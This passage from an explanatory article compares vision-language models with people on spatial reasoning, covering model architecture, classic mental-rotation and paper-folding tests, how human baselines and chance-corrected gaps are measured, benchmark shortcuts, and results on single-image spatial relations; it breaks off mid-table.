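# Spatial reasoning in vision-language models compared with humans: what the benchmarks show

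## Spatial tasks and how a vision-language model handles an image

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Someone can give it a photograph of a kitchen and ask what is on the counter, whether the kettle is to the left of the toaster, or what a person at the sink would have on their right. The last two are spatial questions, which concern where things are, which way they face and how they would look from elsewhere. Researchers have assembled many sets of such questions, known as benchmarks, to compare models with people. Models score below ordinary people on many of these benchmarks, though the strongest models of late 2026 match people on some.

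Researchers disagree about why models fall short on some spatial tasks. A model may fail to pick up the layout of the image, pick it up but reason badly from it, or contain the needed information but not use it. Weighing these explanations requires some knowledge of how a model turns an image into an answer, and of the spatial tests that psychologists gave to people for decades before they were used on models.

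### From image to answer

The survey *Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes the common design of a vision-language model. It joins an existing vision encoder, which turns an image into numbers, to an existing large language model, which has been trained on vast amounts of text to predict how a text continues.

The vision encoder first cuts the image into small square patches. For example, an image 320 pixels on each side, cut into patches 16 pixels on each side, gives a 20-by-20 grid of 400 patches. The encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers, called its features. A typical encoder is a Transformer, the type of network that also underlies language models. Its central operation, attention, updates each patch's features using those of all the others, so the features of a plain brown patch can reflect that it belongs to a table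 leg. Attention does not itself account for the order of the patches, so the network also needs a code for each patch's position. Without these codes, shuffling the patches would not change the features computed for each one.

A connecting layer then converts the features into the numerical format that the language model uses for words. Some designs combine the converted features and the words of the question in a single input, while in others the language model draws on the features through a separate attention step. The language model then produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the image features, the question and the text so far. If the model writes out a chain of thought (reasoning that comes before the answer), it produces that in the same way.

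None of these steps builds an explicit map or 3D model of the scene. If a VLM has one, it is implicit in the features, as a by-product of training.

### Where spatial information can go missing

A photograph flattens a three-dimensional scene, so some spatial information is lost before the model processes the image. For example, a small box nearby can fill the same area of the image as a large one far off. People looking at the same photograph face the same loss but make up for much of it using overlap, shading and the familiar sizes of things, so the flattening alone can't explain a gap between people and models.

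The encoder is a more likely cause. Liu and colleagues point out that developers train encoders mainly to match images with language, and only incidentally to preserve geometry. The best-known method, contrastive learning, moves an image's features closer to those of its own caption and further from those of other captions. A caption might mention a mug beside a laptop, but it will rarely give the distance between them or the angle of the mug's handle, so an encoder can match images to captions well while recording either detail only roughly.

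The hand-over to the language model may lose more spatial information. The grid of patches becomes a single row. In the 20-by-20 example, two patches side by side usually stay neighbours in the row, while a patch directly below another lands 20 places later, and the model has to recover their vertical closeness from the position codes. According to the survey, this stage preserves depth order, orientation and continuous distance only weakly. When a question involves several photographs of one room, the encoder's features for each photograph seldom combine into one consistent scene.

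The language model's training data contains "cup on table" far more often than "cup under table", so the model may produce the more common phrase without using what the image shows. Its output is also imprecise, because words like "left" and "behind" each cover a wide range of positions.

All of these losses are possible, but how much each matters is less certain. For the encoder, Liu and colleagues cite tests in which models name the objects correctly but fail on questions about their precise arrangement. This could happen because the encoder dropped the arrangement, or because the language model received it intact but didn't use it. Wrong answers alone don't separate the two cases, which is why some researchers use a probe, a small model trained to read a given fact from another model's internal features.

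### The tests psychologists made for people

Intelligence tests have included spatial questions since the first Binet–Simon test of 1905 (Humphreys and Lubinski, 1996, *Assessing Spatial Visualization*). In the First World War, the US Army's Beta test, for recruits who could not read English, had a number of spatial items, while the Alpha test, for those who could, had few. In the Second World War, the American military weighted its tests by how well each predicted success in a particular air-crew job. For pilots, spatial visualization and spatial orientation had positive weights, while reading comprehension, arithmetic reasoning and mathematics had weights of zero.

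In 1938 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone reported a spatial factor among the "primary mental abilities", using factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. But people who do well on spatial tests also tend to do well on verbal ones. Many intelligence tests give a verbal score and a "performance" score that depends heavily on spatial items, and Humphreys and Lubinski put the correlation between the two at about 0.7 to 0.8. This correlation in people gives little reason to expect that a system trained mostly on text will be as good with space as it is with words.

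In the most famous spatial experiment, reported in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, Shepard and Metzler (1971) showed eight adults 1,600 pairs of line drawings each. Every drawing depicted an arm of ten cubes with three right-angled bends. In half the pairs, the two arms had the same shape and differed only by a rotation of 0° to 180°. In the other half, one arm was also a mirror image of the other, so no rotation could make them match. Participants pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different". Shepard and Metzler used mirror images so that participants couldn't tell the arms apart by a single distinctive part, since an arm and its reflection have the same number of cubes and the same bends.

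For the matching pairs, response time rose linearly with the angle, from about 1 second at 0° to between 4 and 6 seconds at 180°, depending on the person. Turning the object in depth took no longer than turning the drawing flat on the page. Participants said they imagined one object turning until it lined up with the other. The slope implies an average speed of roughly 60° per second.

They also made mistakes only 3.2% of the time on average. The well-known result is therefore about how long people take on a task they nearly always get right, whereas benchmarks for models mostly count right answers. A high score on such figures would not show that a model does anything like rotation.

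Vandenberg and Kuse (1978), in *Mental Rotations, a Group Test of Three-Dimensional Spatial Visualization*, turned the cube figures into a paper-and-pencil test. Each item has a target figure and four candidates, two of which show the target at a new angle. Scores correlated strongly with other tests of spatial visualization and had almost no correlation with verbal ability. This separation is much sharper than the one in broad intelligence scores. Vandenberg and Kuse also found sex differences at every age they examined, with men doing better on average, so a human comparison group's score depends partly on its mix of men and women.

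*Manual for Kit of Reference Tests for Cognitive Factors* (French, Ekstrom and Price, 1963) traces two tests of mental folding back to Thurstone. In the Paper Folding Test, drawings show a square sheet being folded two or three times and then a hole being punched through it. The test-taker picks, from five drawings, the one that shows the sheet fully opened. Each part allows three minutes for ten items. In the Surface Development Test, the test-taker sees a solid next to the flat pattern that folds up into it, and matches edges of the pattern to edges of the solid. A mark on one face in both drawings shows which way round the pattern goes. Benchmarks for models now include similar tasks with cubes.

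The Mental Cutting Test began in a 1939 American university entrance examination. Each of its 25 items shows a solid with a plane slicing through it, and the test-taker chooses the shape of the cut from five options. (A cut is different from a projection, the flat image of a solid seen from a given direction such as the front or the top. A projection can include parts of the solid at any depth.)

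### One object or several, still or transformed

Despite all these tests, psychologists never agreed on a list of spatial abilities. In *The malleability of spatial skills*, a review of 217 studies of spatial training, Uttal, Meadow and colleagues say this is because test-makers wrote the items first, without a theory of what spatial ability was, and then searched the scores for patterns. They propose sorting tasks by two distinctions instead.

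One is between intrinsic information, which concerns the parts of a single object and how they fit together, and extrinsic information, which concerns how objects stand to one another or to their surroundings. The other is between static tasks, where everything stays put, and dynamic tasks, where the test-taker has to imagine a change. Their example is a garden shed, which extends easily to all four combinations:

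| | Static | Transformed (dynamic) |
|---|---|---|
| **Within one object (intrinsic)** | Telling a rake from a hoe by its shape | Imagining the rake upside down |
| **Between objects (extrinsic)** | Noticing that the hoe hangs between the rake and the shovel | Working out how the row of tools would look from the far end of the shed |

Mental rotation, paper folding and surface development belong in the top right. Perspective taking, or working out what a scene looks like from a position other than the camera's, belongs in the bottom right. The scheme also separates tasks that older ones grouped together. A widely used classification from 1985 put paper folding in the same category as finding a simple figure hidden in a complex drawing, although only paper folding involves imagining a change. There is some evidence that static and dynamic abilities are distinct in people. Uttal and colleagues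 cite studies in which the people who excel at picturing objects in detail, often artists, were a different group from those who excel at mentally transforming them, often scientists.

Spatial-DISE, a benchmark for VLMs, builds on the scheme. Liu and colleagues add a third distinction, between qualitative questions ("is the lamp left of the sofa?") and quantitative ones ("how tall is the table in metres?"). They keep five of the eight resulting combinations as distinct enough to be useful.

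### Reference frames

The meaning of words such as "left" and "behind" depends on the reference frame, which is the viewpoint or set of axes used to interpret them. The frame can be based on the camera, an object, or the room.

A photograph might show a toy car on a table, with its headlights pointing at the camera and a coin beside it on the left of the image. The coin is to the left of the car in the camera's frame but to the right in the car's frame, because a driver facing the camera would have it on their right. In the room's frame, it might be on the window side of the car. If the photographer moves to the opposite side of the table, the coin will be to the right of the car in the camera's frame, but its position in the other two frames won't change.

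The two frames sometimes agree. If the car faces the camera, a second coin placed beyond it is behind the car in both the camera's frame and the car's. If the car faces away, the frames agree about left and right but disagree about front and behind. When a question has the same answer in both frames, a correct reply doesn't show which frame the model used. And if a question doesn't specify a frame, a reply marked wrong may be correct in another frame.

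Liu and colleagues report that current models have no explicit mechanism for keeping track of frames, and that they often swap left with right or front with back when a test involves several views. (Confusingly, the survey also applies the phrase "frame of reference" to the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic information, which is a different matter. The question about the coin and the car is extrinsic in every frame.)

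### Perception, reasoning and what falls between

In the debate over models, perception means working out from the image what is where, and reasoning means deriving the answer from a correct description. In the toy car example, perception means recognizing that the car faces the camera and that the coin is on the left of the picture. Reasoning means concluding from those facts that the coin is on the car's right, which someone could do without ever seeing the photograph.

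Paper folding can be divided in the same way, into perception, which is reading the folds and the position of the hole off the drawings, and reasoning, which is working out the reflections and needs no picture. For example, a square sheet with sides of length 1 is folded right half over left, then top half down over bottom, and a hole is punched 0.2 from the left edge and 0.3 from the bottom. Unfolding the top half adds a reflected hole at height 0.7. Unfolding the right half reflects both holes, adding two more at 0.8 from the left edge. The sheet ends up with four holes, at (0.2, 0.3), (0.2, 0.7), (0.8, 0.3) and (0.8, 0.7).

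But people don't describe doing such tasks this way. Shepard and Metzler's participants spoke of watching an object turn in the mind, which sounds closer to seeing than to deduction. Psychologists have argued ever since about how people do the task, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Rotation* sets out the main positions. Shepard held that people rotate an image as a whole. Critics replied that they might compare the figures piece by piece. Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter, who tracked people's eyes during the task, suggested that larger angles take longer because they require more glances between the two drawings.

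Later experiments counted against the eye-movement account. Lynn Cooper and Shepard showed people a single tilted letter and asked whether it was normal or mirror-reversed. Response times still rose with the tilt, even though there was no second drawing to glance at. People blind from birth also show a rotation effect, presumably by imagining how shapes feel. These results are good evidence that the effect is real and doesn't depend on sight, but they don't establish the mechanism behind it.

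So mental transformation fits neither definition neatly, and researchers can classify the same mistake differently. Suppose a model picks the wrong drawing of the unfolded sheet. Liu and colleagues define spatial reasoning as actively manipulating an internal representation, such as by imagining a rotation, so by their definition the mistake is a failure of reasoning. A researcher who thinks that unfolding requires a detailed, picture-like representation, and that the vision encoder never supplied one, will call it a failure of perception.

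When an experimenter replaces the image with text, the result also depends on how detailed the description is. "A folded sheet with a hole near one corner" is accurate but leaves out too much to answer from, while an equally accurate list of coordinates reduces the problem to a few subtractions. The experimenter has to choose something between these extremes. A model that fails with the thin description may have lacked facts it needed, and one that succeeds with the coordinates may not have needed to do the step it fails at when it works from the picture.

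## How a gap between humans and models is measured

The simplest measure is the raw gap, the human score minus the model's score. If people answer 83.3% of a set of questions correctly and the best model answers 39.7% correctly, the raw gap is 43.6 percentage points.

The raw gap takes no account of guessing. With four options per question, random guessing scores about 25% (the chance level), so the model in this example is only 14.7 points better than a guesser. The chance-corrected share is the fraction of the distance from chance to human level that the model has covered:

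(model − chance) / (human − chance) = (39.7 − 25) / (83.3 − 25) = 14.7 / 58.3 ≈ 25%

Dividing 39.7 by 83.3 without correcting for guessing would give 48%, almost twice the corrected figure. The correction matters most when comparing tests in different formats. A model that scores 70% where people score 90% is 20 points behind in any format, but it has covered 50% of the distance from chance to the human score if the questions have two options, 69% if they have four, and 78% if the answers are open and guessing almost never works.

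Some researchers correct each score separately. Wang, Tan and colleagues do this with "chance-adjusted accuracy" in *SITE*, a benchmark that mixes questions with two to six options. They take the number of right answers, subtract the number expected from guessing, and divide the result by the total number of questions minus that expected number. Guessing scores 0, answering everything correctly scores 100, and doing worse than guessing gives a negative score. In the example above, people would get 77.7 and the model 19.6, so the model's score is still 25% of people's.

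Both formulas assume that someone who doesn't know the answer picks at random from all the options. But a test-taker can often rule out one or two, so the corrected scores are still somewhat too high.

### What a human score depends on

Many benchmarks have no human baseline (the score of a group of people on the same questions). Of 101 papers introducing benchmarks of questions about images that Kang, Wang and colleagues reviewed in *HumanVQA* (2026), 52 gave no human score and another 28 gave one without the number of people tested. Only one paper stated a time limit. By comparison, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI, calls for the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, how long they had, and any differences between their test and the AI's.

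Kang and colleagues tested how much viewing conditions affect human scores. They gave people 960 questions from ten benchmarks, some of them spatial, under four conditions, and cut every question to two options. People scored 66.9% when the image appeared for 80 milliseconds before the question, and 81.0% when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Of the 20 models tested on the same questions, 13 beat the first human score and 6 beat the second. Benchmark designers don't normally show people images so briefly, so this range probably overstates the differences between real baselines. But even with unlimited viewing, people who saw the question only after the image scored 5 points lower than those who saw it first.

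Human scores also depend on how the images are displayed. V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images, has a published human score of 99%, but people in the *HumanVQA* study never got above 61% on a sample of its questions. They saw each image at a fixed size, so some details may have been too small to make out. A baseline like this understates the gap, because people who could zoom in would do better.

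The choice of human participants can change whether people or models score higher. *Towards Foundation Models for 3D Vision* (2024) reports that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, scored 61.6% on a test of long chains of spatial relations, while Google's Gemini 1.5 scored 83.6%. The paper argues that people would do better with full attention and enough time. *OmniSpatial* (2025) instead tested six graduate students with backgrounds in vision and robotics, who averaged about 89%. Neither group is a random sample of the public.

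The human score also depends on how people's answers are combined. In *OmniSpatial*, three people answered each question and the majority decided the final answer. If each person is right 89% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 97% of the time. People tend to make mistakes on the same hard questions, so the real gain is smaller, but a majority vote is still more accurate than a typical person.

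Small samples add uncertainty. Suppose 30 people answer one question each and 28 get it right, for a score of 93.3%. The usual textbook formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 84% to 102%, which is impossible at the upper end. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. With p as the proportion correct, n as the number of answers and z = 1.96, its centre and half-width are:

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n) = 0.884

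half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n) = 0.097

The interval runs from about 79% to 98%. A model that scores 85% on the same kind of question could be better or worse than the population these 30 people came from.

A human baseline from a handful of people is uncertain even if they answer many questions. If five people each answer 1,000 questions, a confidence interval calculated from the 5,000 answers will be very narrow, but it describes how well those five people do. A different five might do noticeably better or worse. *SpatiaLQA* (2026) is an extreme case, with a human baseline from a single participant.

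People and models often don't answer the same questions, because people are slow and expensive to test and researchers usually give them a subset. In *Spatial CAPTCHA* (2025), people scored 89.5% on 70 items, while the models took the full benchmark. The scores are still comparable if the subset is representative. *SpaceDG* (2026), which tests spatial questions on degraded images, checked this by giving 13 models both the full set of 9,918 questions and the 900 used for people. Their scores on the two sets differed by 0.8 points on average.

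The subset used for *SITE* looks less representative of the full benchmark. Wang and colleagues gave people 50 questions from each of six categories. In the category about 3D information, OpenAI's GPT-4o had a chance-adjusted score of 26.9 on the full benchmark but only 11.0 on the 50 questions that people answered. People scored 54.7. The gap is therefore 44 points on the same questions, but comparing the human score with the model's score on the full set would make it appear to be 28.

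### Why human scores range from below 70% to 97%

The table compares several baselines. Its scores for *MindCube* (2025) and *MMSI-Bench* (2025), which both use questions about several views of a scene, come from *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence*. In that paper, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the same models on eight spatial benchmarks.

| Benchmark | People tested | Conditions | Human score |
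|---|---|---|---|
| *MMSI-Bench* | 5 adults who had not helped to annotate the data | Unlimited time, free switching between images | 97.2% |
| *MindCube* | 5 annotators | Each answered every question in a smaller version of the benchmark | 94.6% |
| *SpatiaLQA* | 1 participant | Filled in an answer template | Above 90% on every measure |
| *OmniSpatial* | 6 graduate students in vision and robotics | Random subsets, three people per question | About 89% |
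| *SITE* | 7 participants | 50 questions in each of six categories | 67.5 (chance-adjusted) |
| *Towards Foundation Models for 3D Vision* | Mechanical Turk workers | Average worker, not best performance | 61.6% |

The human score on *SITE* looks unusually low partly because it is on a different scale, which adjusts for chance. About 62% of the benchmark's questions have four options and 20% have two, so guessing would get roughly 29% right. If the subset given to people has the same mix, a chance-adjusted score of 67.5 corresponds to about 77% of answers correct. This is still low, but the gap with *MMSI-Bench* shrinks from about 30 points to about 20.

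The rest of the difference probably comes from the questions. Wang and colleagues drew most of them from 30 existing datasets, and some are unsuited to unaided human judgment. One kind asks for the camera's transformation matrix, a grid of numbers that describes how the camera moved. Others involve counting objects or tracing a route through a long video. People's chance-adjusted scores were 52.5 for movement and navigation and 54.7 for 3D information, but 87.5 for questions that combine several views.

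People did far better on two tasks that the *SITE* team designed. In one, they matched a picture taken from a person's own viewpoint with one taken of the same scene from outside, and they got every question right. In the other, they put shuffled video frames in order, using a video from a different viewpoint as a guide, and scored 96 to 98. For the second task, annotators had already removed ambiguous and extremely difficult cases. Such filtering is sensible, since a question with no clear answer can't measure ability, but it means near-perfect human scores are partly due to how the benchmark was built.

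A low human baseline makes models look closer to people. Cai and colleagues measured GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025, at 61.9 on *SITE*, less than 6 points below the human score. They urge caution about this result because the human baseline is much lower than on other benchmarks. The overall score also averages over very different categories. On the subset of questions that people answered, the older GPT-4o scored 32 points below them overall but about 70 points below them on multi-view questions (17.8 against 87.5).

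### Shortcuts that hide the gap

A model can get a spatial question right without any spatial ability. This raises the model's score and makes the gap look smaller than it is.

A model may be able to guess the correct answer from the answer options alone. CV-Bench, a single-image benchmark, includes questions about which of two named objects is closer to the camera. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, found that books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that offer them as an option, while a bookcase is the closer object in none of the 42 that offer it. A model that had learned this pattern could do very well on those questions without the image.

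A model can also score well by always giving the most common answer. In VSI-Bench, which asks about videos of indoor scenes, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2". The score from this strategy is therefore a better baseline than the score from random guessing.

Brown and colleagues measured how much a model could gain from such patterns by training a text-only model on four-fifths of a benchmark's questions and answers and testing it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every question had been used for testing. Training raised the model's score from 24.7 to 42.7 on VSI-Bench and from 47.3 to 60.3 on CV-Bench. Models don't normally train on a benchmark's answers, so these gains don't show how much any existing model exploits the patterns.

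For existing models, the standard check is a no-image control, in which researchers remove the images and keep the prompt, options and scoring the same. Whatever the model still scores did not require seeing the images. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) includes this control for GPT-6 Astra, a leading OpenAI model of late 2026, on 522 visual tasks. The model scored 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without. In three attempts at each task without images, it passed 67 tasks at least once but only 4 all three times, which suggests that most of its successes were lucky guesses. A single run could not have shown this. Other benchmarks are easier to answer without images. *OneScene-Bench* (2026), which tests questions about several photographs of one scene, reports that models achieve "non-trivial accuracy" without them.

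No-image controls can miss shortcuts in two ways. First, a model may score near chance without images today and still be able to learn the shortcuts later. On VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, the text-only model scored 25.5 before training and 39.1 after. Second, some shortcuts are in the image, so the control removes them along with it. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, cite work in which models judged an object to be farther away because it was higher in the picture. Higher objects often are farther away in photographs, so this shortcut raises scores, but a no-image control can't detect it.

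Leaked test items would also hide the gap, since a model trained on the questions and answers could recall them. Outsiders find leaks hard to confirm because they usually can't inspect the training data. *SITE* is at some risk because 6,943 of its 8,068 questions come from datasets that were already public.

Fine-tuning (further training on examples of a particular task) can come close to leakage even when no test items leak. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on 10,000 questions made with VSI-Bench's templates but using different scenes. The model's score rose by 20.4 points, to 57.1, with video and by 18.8 points, to 44.7, without it, so most of the gain did not depend on seeing the video.

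The same team then removed the 2,768 of VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions that were easiest to answer from statistical patterns. On the remaining questions, the fine-tuned model scored 48.7 with video and 32.0 without it. Some improvements on VSI-Bench don't depend on these shortcuts. *SpatialDuet* (2026) describes a specialized spatial system that beat an earlier model by 6.9 points on the benchmark's test questions and by about the same margin on the filtered version.

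### Formats and settings that can widen or narrow it

Changing from multiple choice to open answers usually lowers scores. In *OVO-S-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of spatial questions about streaming video, GPT-5.4 answered the same 200 questions in both formats and got 55.5% right with options and 45.0% without. The score drops partly because the model makes fewer lucky guesses and partly because it can no longer use the options to work out what kind of answer to look for.

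People, like models, tend to score lower when they aren't given answer options. In *SpaceDG*, people scored 90.2% on multiple-choice questions and 61.2% on questions that required a number, although the two sets contained different questions. *SPATIALAB* (Wasi, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) has the same questions with and without options. Without them, people's score fell from 87.6% to 64.9% and the best model's from 54.9% to 40.9%, which narrowed the raw gap from 32.7 to 24.0 points. On another benchmark, removing the options could widen the gap if models relied on them more than people did.

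The number of answer options has a similar effect, but correcting for chance removes much of it. When Kang and colleagues restored the original two to five options on 192 of their questions, the score of people who read the question first and had unlimited viewing time fell from 73.6% to 57.8%. As a share of the distance from chance to a perfect score, it fell only from about 47% to 44%.

Exact match counts an answer as right only if every part of it is right, which can greatly inflate a gap. Suppose a question asks for the positions of six objects, and people get each position right 98% of the time and a model 90% of the time. The gap is 8 points per object. If the mistakes are independent, people get all six right 0.98⁶ ≈ 89% of the time and the model 0.90⁶ ≈ 53%, so the gap grows to about 35 points. Exact match can therefore make a slightly less accurate model look as if it lacks an ability.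 It is still reasonable if a partly wrong answer would be useless, as it might be for a robot that has to avoid all six objects.

Partial credit reduces this effect. In the trial on *OVO-S-Bench*, 20% of GPT-5.4's open answers were partly correct, and giving them half marks raised its score from 45.0% to 55.0%. This is almost exactly its multiple-choice score, but only because two opposite effects happen to offset each other. Multiple choice helps the model with answers it could not produce alone, but gives no credit for partly correct ones.

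The same model can look strong or weak depending on how repeated attempts are scored. On *Spatial CAPTCHA*, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 31.0% on a single try, 56.0% when one correct answer in several tries was enough, and 10.3% when every try had to be correct. Random guessing would score 21.4%, 51.1% and 1.1% respectively, so the model's highest score is only 4.9 percentage points above chance.

A limit on answer length can inflate the measured gap. Cai and colleagues capped answers at 16,384 tokens, and xAI's Grok-4 often exceeded this on SpatialViz, a benchmark that includes mental rotation and folding. They marked the cut-off answers wrong, and Grok-4 scored 19.4%, below the chance level of 25%. The low score partly reflects the cap, since Grok-4 might have answered some of those questions correctly if it had been able to finish.

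More reasoning doesn't always help, though. Cai and colleagues tested models on *SITE* with the benchmark's own prompt, which asks for a direct answer, and with one that asks for step-by-step reasoning first. Asking for reasoning lowered the score of the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 36.5 to 32.0, while GPT-5 scored about 62 with both prompts. *OneScene-Bench* likewise reports that the reasoning versions of models generally did worse at counting objects across photographs. A poorly chosen prompt makes the gap look larger, while reporting only the best result from many prompts makes it look smaller, particularly if the people had just one attempt.

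### Contradictory answers and consistent mistakes

Rewording a question or swapping its parts can show that a model's right answer was accidental. *Self-Evolving Spatial Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Geometric Logic Consistency* (2026) describes a model that was asked which hand a woman was using. Given the options "A. left" and "B. right", it correctly chose B. When the options were swapped, it chose B again, which was now wrong. Adding "NOT" to the question did not change its answer either. This is only one example, but *SpinBench*, a benchmark of rotation and perspective, evaluated 43 models and also reports inconsistent answers to symmetrical and reworded questions. People scored 91.2% on the benchmark.

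One remedy for position bias is to ask each multiple-choice question several times, moving the right answer to a new position each time. With four options, a model that always chooses B will score 25% if every version counts separately, but 0% if it has to get all four versions right. Random guessing falls from 25% to 0.4% under the stricter rule. The ordinary score therefore understates the gap, while the strict score overstates it if the people answered each question only once. Cai and colleagues found that rotating the options left the ranking of models broadly the same, so they mostly used a single version. This is reasonable for ranking models, but the gap between models and people could still change even if the ranking doesn't.

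Swapping left and right tests something closer to spatial understanding. If the cup is left of the plate, the plate must be right of the cup. Cui and colleagues studied left–right questions in three families of open models and found that in most of the remaining errors, the model gave the same relation whichever object it was asked about. For example, a model might say that the cup is left of the plate and also that the plate is left of the cup. One of these answers is right, so the model would get full marks on a benchmark that included only that question.

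*Seeking in Space* (2026) applies the same idea to perspective taking. It pairs questions that swap the viewer's position with the object the viewer faces, so the right answers are mirror images. When proprietary models could explore the scene themselves, their answers to these pairs contradicted each other 10% to 37% of the time, compared with 75% expected from chance. They almost never contradicted themselves when comparing distances they had already estimated.

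However, a model can be consistent without being accurate. In *Consistent Yet Wrong*, Bhat and Yamasaki (2026) built a test called ViewDiag, in which models estimate the distance in metres between two marked regions of a scene. It has 1,308 questions covering 176 pairs of regions, each seen from 2 to 10 views. The true distance doesn't change when the camera moves, so a good model should give the same answer from every view, but so will a model that always answers "2 metres" regardless of the image.

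Several models often repeated the same answer when estimating distances. Qwen2-VL-7B gave its most common answer to 40% of the questions and had an average error of 6.4 metres. LLaVA-1.6 gave its most common answer 56% of the time and had an average error of 7.8 metres. ZoeDepth, which was built to estimate depth rather than answer questions in words, almost never repeated an answer and had an average error of 4.6 metres. Much of the error comes from the long distances in outdoor driving scenes. On one set of real indoor scenes, Qwen2-VL-7B was off by about 1 metre.

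Bhat and Yamasaki also compared the models' internal features for pairs of views that had received the same answer. The features differed between views in Qwen2-VL-7B but were nearly identical in SpatialRGPT, a model specialized for spatial questions. The Qwen2-VL-7B result would fit a model that encodes the change of view but still outputs a number it often gives. It would also fit a model that correctly recognizes an unchanged distance from a new angle, so the features are informative only when considered together with the large errors.

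Some of the contrast with ZoeDepth may come from rounding, since a depth estimator outputs distances to several decimal places while a language model, like a person, tends to give round numbers such as 2 or 5. But rounding alone wouldn't produce errors of several metres. ViewDiag has no human baseline and mostly covers small open models that newer systems have overtaken, so it doesn't give an estimate of the current gap. Its narrower result is that agreement across views can't replace a check against the true distance.

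## Relations between objects in a single image

The simplest spatial questions concern two objects in one picture, such as whether the cup is to the left of the plate or whether the dog is under the table. A viewer can answer some of these just by comparing positions in the flat image, but others require judging depth or the direction an object faces.

| Relation | What settles it | A hard case |
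|---|---|---|
| Left or right, from the camera | Position across the image | A lamp stands in front of a long sofa, slightly left of its middle |
| Above or below | Usually height in the image | A rug at the far end of a room is higher in the picture than a nearby coffee table, but isn't above it |
| Nearer or farther | Depth | A toy car close to the camera covers as much of the picture as a real car down the street |
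| Inside | Depth and the container's shape | A spoon visible through a glass jar could be in the jar or behind it |
| Touching | Depth | A ball's outline meets a wall's, although the ball is a metre in front of the wall |
| Facing | The object's orientation | A chair in near-profile could point at the television or just past it |
| Left or right, from the object | Position and orientation | A car faces the viewer, so a cone on the car's left appears to its right in the picture |

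"In front of" and "behind" depend on depth in the camera's reference frame, but on the object's orientation in its own.

### From the early tests to scores above 90%

Visual Spatial Reasoning (VSR), a benchmark from 2023, has about 10,000 items in which a model judges whether a sentence correctly describes the spatial relation between two objects in an everyday photograph. The best early score that Wasi and colleagues list is 70.1%, from the model LXMERT. Guessing would give about 50%.

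Some spatial relations in everyday photographs are easy to guess, since cups are usually on tables. In *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) introduced What'sUp, a benchmark designed to prevent such guessing. Its photographs show the same objects in different arrangements, such as a dog under a table and the same dog on top of it. All 18 models they tested did poorly on this and two related tests. One version of BLIP nearly matched people on a popular set of general questions about images, but scored only 56% on the new tests. Kamath and colleagues found that a widely used collection of training captions contained little reliable information about spatial relations. They could not fix the problem by giving more weight to captions with prepositions or by fine-tuning on their own data.

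Newer models have mostly overcome earlier models' difficulty with basic spatial relations. *Lost in Space?* (Deng, Qiu et al., 2026) reports that most of the models tested score over 90 on basic single-image relations, compared with 46.8 for the older BLIP-2. *OmniSpatial* reports that two leading models of 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, passed 90% on earlier tests of basic relations. One of those tests, EmbSpatial-Bench, dates from 2024, when the best score on it was 49%.

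*OmniSpatial* introduced harder questions, including traffic scenes, geometry puzzles and judgments from other viewpoints. The best model, o3, averaged 56%. People scored 92.6% in the main results, though individual participants averaged about 89%. The viewpoint questions are the most relevant to object relations. On questions from the camera's viewpoint, o3 scored 77% and people 99%. On questions from the viewpoint of someone or something else, o3 scored 48% and people 94%. GPT-4-turbo, given only the text, scored 34% on this second set, just 14 points below o3.

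### The same relation in different words

A high score on a basic test may depend on how its questions are worded. Khemlani, Tran and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Vision language models are unreliable at trivial spatial cognition* using TableTest, 4,032 computer-generated images that each show two objects side by side on a table. They tested three open models, each of which could name at least 96% of the objects when shown them one at a time. The questions were only about left and right, but came in eight formats. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of these formats.

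| Task | InstructBLIP | Llama 3.2 | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a statement is true | 50 | 86 | 95 |
| Pick a true statement from four | 16 | 86 | 84 |
| Pick a false statement from four | 38 | 44 | 43 |
| Answer "Is A to the left of or to the right of B?" | 51 | 98 | 85 |
| Fill in both objects: "The ___ is to the left of the ___" | 36 | 26 | 39 |
| Fill in the relation: "A is to the ___ of B" | 52 | 74 | 84 |

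Llama 3.2 was almost perfect when asked directly, but when it had to pick a false statement from four, two of which were false, it scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Averaged over the three models, accuracy on true-or-false questions was 88% for true statements and 66% for false ones.

The order in which a sentence named the objects also mattered. When InstructBLIP had to fill in the relation, it was right 92% of the time if the sentence began with the object on the left, and 12% if it began with the one on the right. A model that nearly always answered "left" would get about these scores.

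Confusing instructions explain only part of these low scores. When Khemlani and colleagues replaced the image with two sentences giving each object's position, Llama 3.2's score rose from 44% to 85% at picking a false statement and from 26% to 96% at filling in both objects. It could therefore usually follow the instructions when given the positions in words.

The models had only 7 to 11 billion parameters, and stronger ones may be much more consistent. The study also has no human baseline. Khemlani and colleagues assumed people would answer almost perfectly, which is plausible for two objects on a table.

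### Crowded photographs

Real scenes are usually more cluttered than those in TableTest. The average image in *SPATIALAB*, a benchmark by Wasi and colleagues, contains about 21 objects, 12 of them partly hidden. The benchmark has 1,400 questions in six categories, asked in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. InternVL3.5-72B scored highest on multiple choice and GPT-5-mini on open-ended answers. The "Distance covered" column gives the chance-corrected share for multiple choice.

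| Category | Multiple choice: model | Multiple choice: people | Distance covered | Open answers: model | Open answers: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative positioning | 66.0% | 91.5% | 62% | 49.5% | 69.8% |
| Depth and occlusion | 57.1% | 74.1% | 65% | 34.8% | 50.2% |
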